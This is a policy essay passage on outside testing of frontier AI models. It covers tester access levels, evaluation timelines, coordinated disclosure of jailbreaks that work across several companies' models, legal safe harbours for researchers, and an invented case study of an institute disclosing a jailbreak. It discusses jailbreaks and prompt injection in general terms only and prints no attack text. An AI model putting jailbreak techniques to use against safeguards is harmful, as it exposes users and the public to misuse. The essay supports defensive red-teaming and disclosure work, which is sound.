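The most ambitious arrangement is a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. A tester could use it to run secret attacks on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. The company loads its model, the tester loads the attacks, and both check the code that will run. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the agreed result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that such tools still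 need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. All parties also have to be online at the same time.

A simpler version is already in use. OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This told METR something about those results, but METR had to trust OpenAI's account. An enclave would remove that need, though one that releases only a score would also hide mistakes. In the first joint exercise, Singapore found the error in its maths score because the institutes could compare logs.

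### What outside testers need

To judge whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers need access to the model, information about it, and time. Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies, if possible also from a version without refusal training | Basic facts, such as the standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
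| AL2 | Also retrain the model on the tester's own data and see how likely it considers each word | How the company tested the model and how well its filters work | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and red-team transcripts | A release decision that depends on the result |

When a model fails a task at AL1, testers may struggle to tell whether it lacks the ability or their prompts failed to bring it out. Retraining the model, which AL2 allows, gives a better estimate of the most it can do. But even AL2 can reveal company secrets, since outsiders can use word probabilities to work out details such as the model's size. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and offering retraining and word probabilities through a controlled connection.

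The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail, and Charnock and colleagues offer the levels as a way to interpret the word. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers mostly reuse existing methods and can rarely build new ones or repeat a failed test, so finding no problems after a week is weak evidence of safety. A drawback of longer tests is that the company may change the model before release.

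Charnock and colleagues believe companies can probably manage the added risks. They base this mainly on practices from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything a visitor does. That is reasonable, but a stolen model could be worth far more than most of what auditors normally see.

Access has limited public value if testers can't publish. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore asks that evaluators who work inside AI companies keep editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Companies could remove sensitive details from a report only through a time-limited process, and only for reasons such as security or privacy.

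### When one attack works on many models

Someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models usually has to warn each company separately. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. One form had seven fields and another had 53, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to warn a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their open-source system, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and prepares one report for every affected developer, coordinator and database. When it launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few of them.

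A non-disclosure agreement can make it unclear whether a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one company may warn another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to report to an independent clearinghouse instead. It would assess how serious the attack is, tell all affected developers and relevant governments at the same time, and set a deadline for fixes. After the deadline, it would help the researcher publish. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software fixes since 1988.

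Warning companies at the same time matters because attackers can sometimes work out a flaw from its fix, as Anthropic notes about ordinary software. If one company learned of an attack a month early and visibly blocked it, the other companies' models would be exposed.

Governments may also act before anyone has judged how serious the attack is. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned of the Amazon researchers' report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals and couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report and says she wasn't paid to, reached a similar view. She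 called the reported behaviour "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires, and how easily attackers could obtain it. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors, so the Amazon finding would presumably score 0 if Anthropic's tests are right. A company benefits from a low score, which is a good reason to have someone else do the scoring. The draft has no separate score for how many companies' models an attack works on.

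National laws complicate any global system. China's rules on undisclosed flaws in network products, for example, allow a finder to tell a foreign manufacturer but not a foreign clearinghouse. If the rules cover a given attack, a Chinese finder might have to contact each developer directly.

### Legal protection for testers

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* defines a *safe harbour* as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and won't take legal action over it. HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for many companies, introduced a standard version for AI research in January. Companies still have to adopt it, and a safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. GitHub, for example, warns researchers that its safe harbour can't bind third parties. This limit matters particularly for agents, since a single test may involve one company's model, another's email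 service and a third's servers.

In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith research under the main anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reports. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. Jailbreaking usually breaks a company's terms of use, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that AI companies often use restrictive terms to block safety research or suspend researchers who report flaws.

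Britain is encouraging people to report flaws in AI safeguards, but some of those who look for them remain at legal risk under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's cyber agency and AISI have welcomed programmes that pay for such findings. SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers* (2026) covers the argument that other countries now protect researchers better. The government has proposed a reform, but one of its independent advisers, Jen Ellis, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the legal defence researchers had hoped for.

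Signatories to the EU code agree not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators over their tests or publications, which should stop them from closing evaluators' accounts in retaliation as well as from suing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. However, the code is voluntary, and the European Commission notes that its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. It is also unclear whether the code protects a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak without having applied for access.

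### A hypothetical case

In this invented example, an institute in a small Network country finds a jailbreak that works on five models from five companies. Models A, B and C are closed, and D and E are open-weight. The jailbreak succeeds on about 40 percent of harmful requests to each model.

| Day | What the institute does | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Repeats the attack on new requests, has people check the replies, rates the severity and takes legal advice | Four staff members know the prompts |
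| 4 | Warns all five developers and a coordinator on the same day | Each developer gets the prompts that work on its own model |
| 4 | Informs its own government and the other Network institutes | They get the severity and general type of attack, but no prompts |
| 10 | Offers a filter to companies that host D and E | The hosts get the filter and instructions |
| 20 | Retests A and B, whose developers report a fix | A and B get the results |
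| 25 | Asks the coordinator to press C's developer, which hasn't replied | The coordinator gets C's prompts |
| 46 | Publishes, 30 business days after the first warning | The public gets a general description, success rates and the dates of the fixes |

On day 20, the institute sends 300 new variants of the attack to A and to B, and none succeed. If the variants are a fair sample, the true success rate on each model is probably below 1 percent. Repeating only the original prompts would have shown that the developers had blocked those prompts, but not whether they had blocked the method.

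Copies of D and E that people have already downloaded are a weak reason to keep this jailbreak secret. The developers can release safer versions but can't update those copies, so the institute would never publish if it waited for them all to disappear. Secrecy also does less good here, because anyone who runs D or E can remove its safeguards without the jailbreak. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

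Model C is a better reason to restrict publication, because the prompts still work on it. On day 46 the institute could publish the general description but hold back the prompts. It might also name C's developer, which would put pressure on the company but direct attackers to its model. A sensible compromise is to give the developer a final warning through the coordinator and name it if that fails. Once C has a fix, the institute can add most of the prompts to garak and hold back the rest for testing future models.

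The decision would be different for a prompt injection, which would threaten customers of businesses that still ran old copies of D and E. The institute should keep the working text private for much longer and first publish advice on limiting what an assistant can do without its user's approval.

### Who restriction leaves out

An obvious objection is that rich countries and large companies will decide who counts as trustworthy, and will mostly choose one another. There is evidence for this. A speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* says that companies give explicit permission only through selective programmes, while researchers without connections fear losing their accounts or a future job. When the US government relaxed its restrictions on Mythos 5, it approved a set of American organisations before foreign partners. Thurnherr's scheme would also let Britain and the United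 States share their most sensitive information only with chosen allies.

Publishing everything wouldn't necessarily help poorer countries, however, because they are likely to have fewer specialists to repair systems after an attack becomes public. They would gain more from clear rules for access. The EU code requires signatories to publish the criteria by which they select independent evaluators, and governments could likewise publish criteria for access to restricted test sets. An institute that met the security requirements would then qualify wherever it was. One that couldn't meet them could send an employee to work at an institute that did, or have the test run there and choose some of the questions itself.

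This would leave some inequality, because companies will probably keep giving early access to the governments that can regulate them. But a small country would still have the published harness, standards and scoring rules, which cover much of what it needs to test a public model.

### When secrets leak

Another objection is that restricted material leaks anyway, so restriction mainly hinders honest researchers. Leaks do become more likely as more people hold a secret. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking an attack in any year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent in one year and 45 percent in three, but only about 2 percent during a six-week embargo.

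Wide sharing therefore suits secrets that matter only for a short time, such as a jailbreak that developers are already fixing. Institutes can reduce the risk further by giving each recipient only what it needs and recording who opens each file. They could also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that they can trace a leak to its source.

A test set about biological weapons may stay dangerous for decades, so it needs much stricter limits. It makes more sense for one or two institutes to hold such a set and run it for the others than for ten to keep copies. If it leaks, the holders should tell every country that relies on it, because models trained on the leaked material could get misleading scores.
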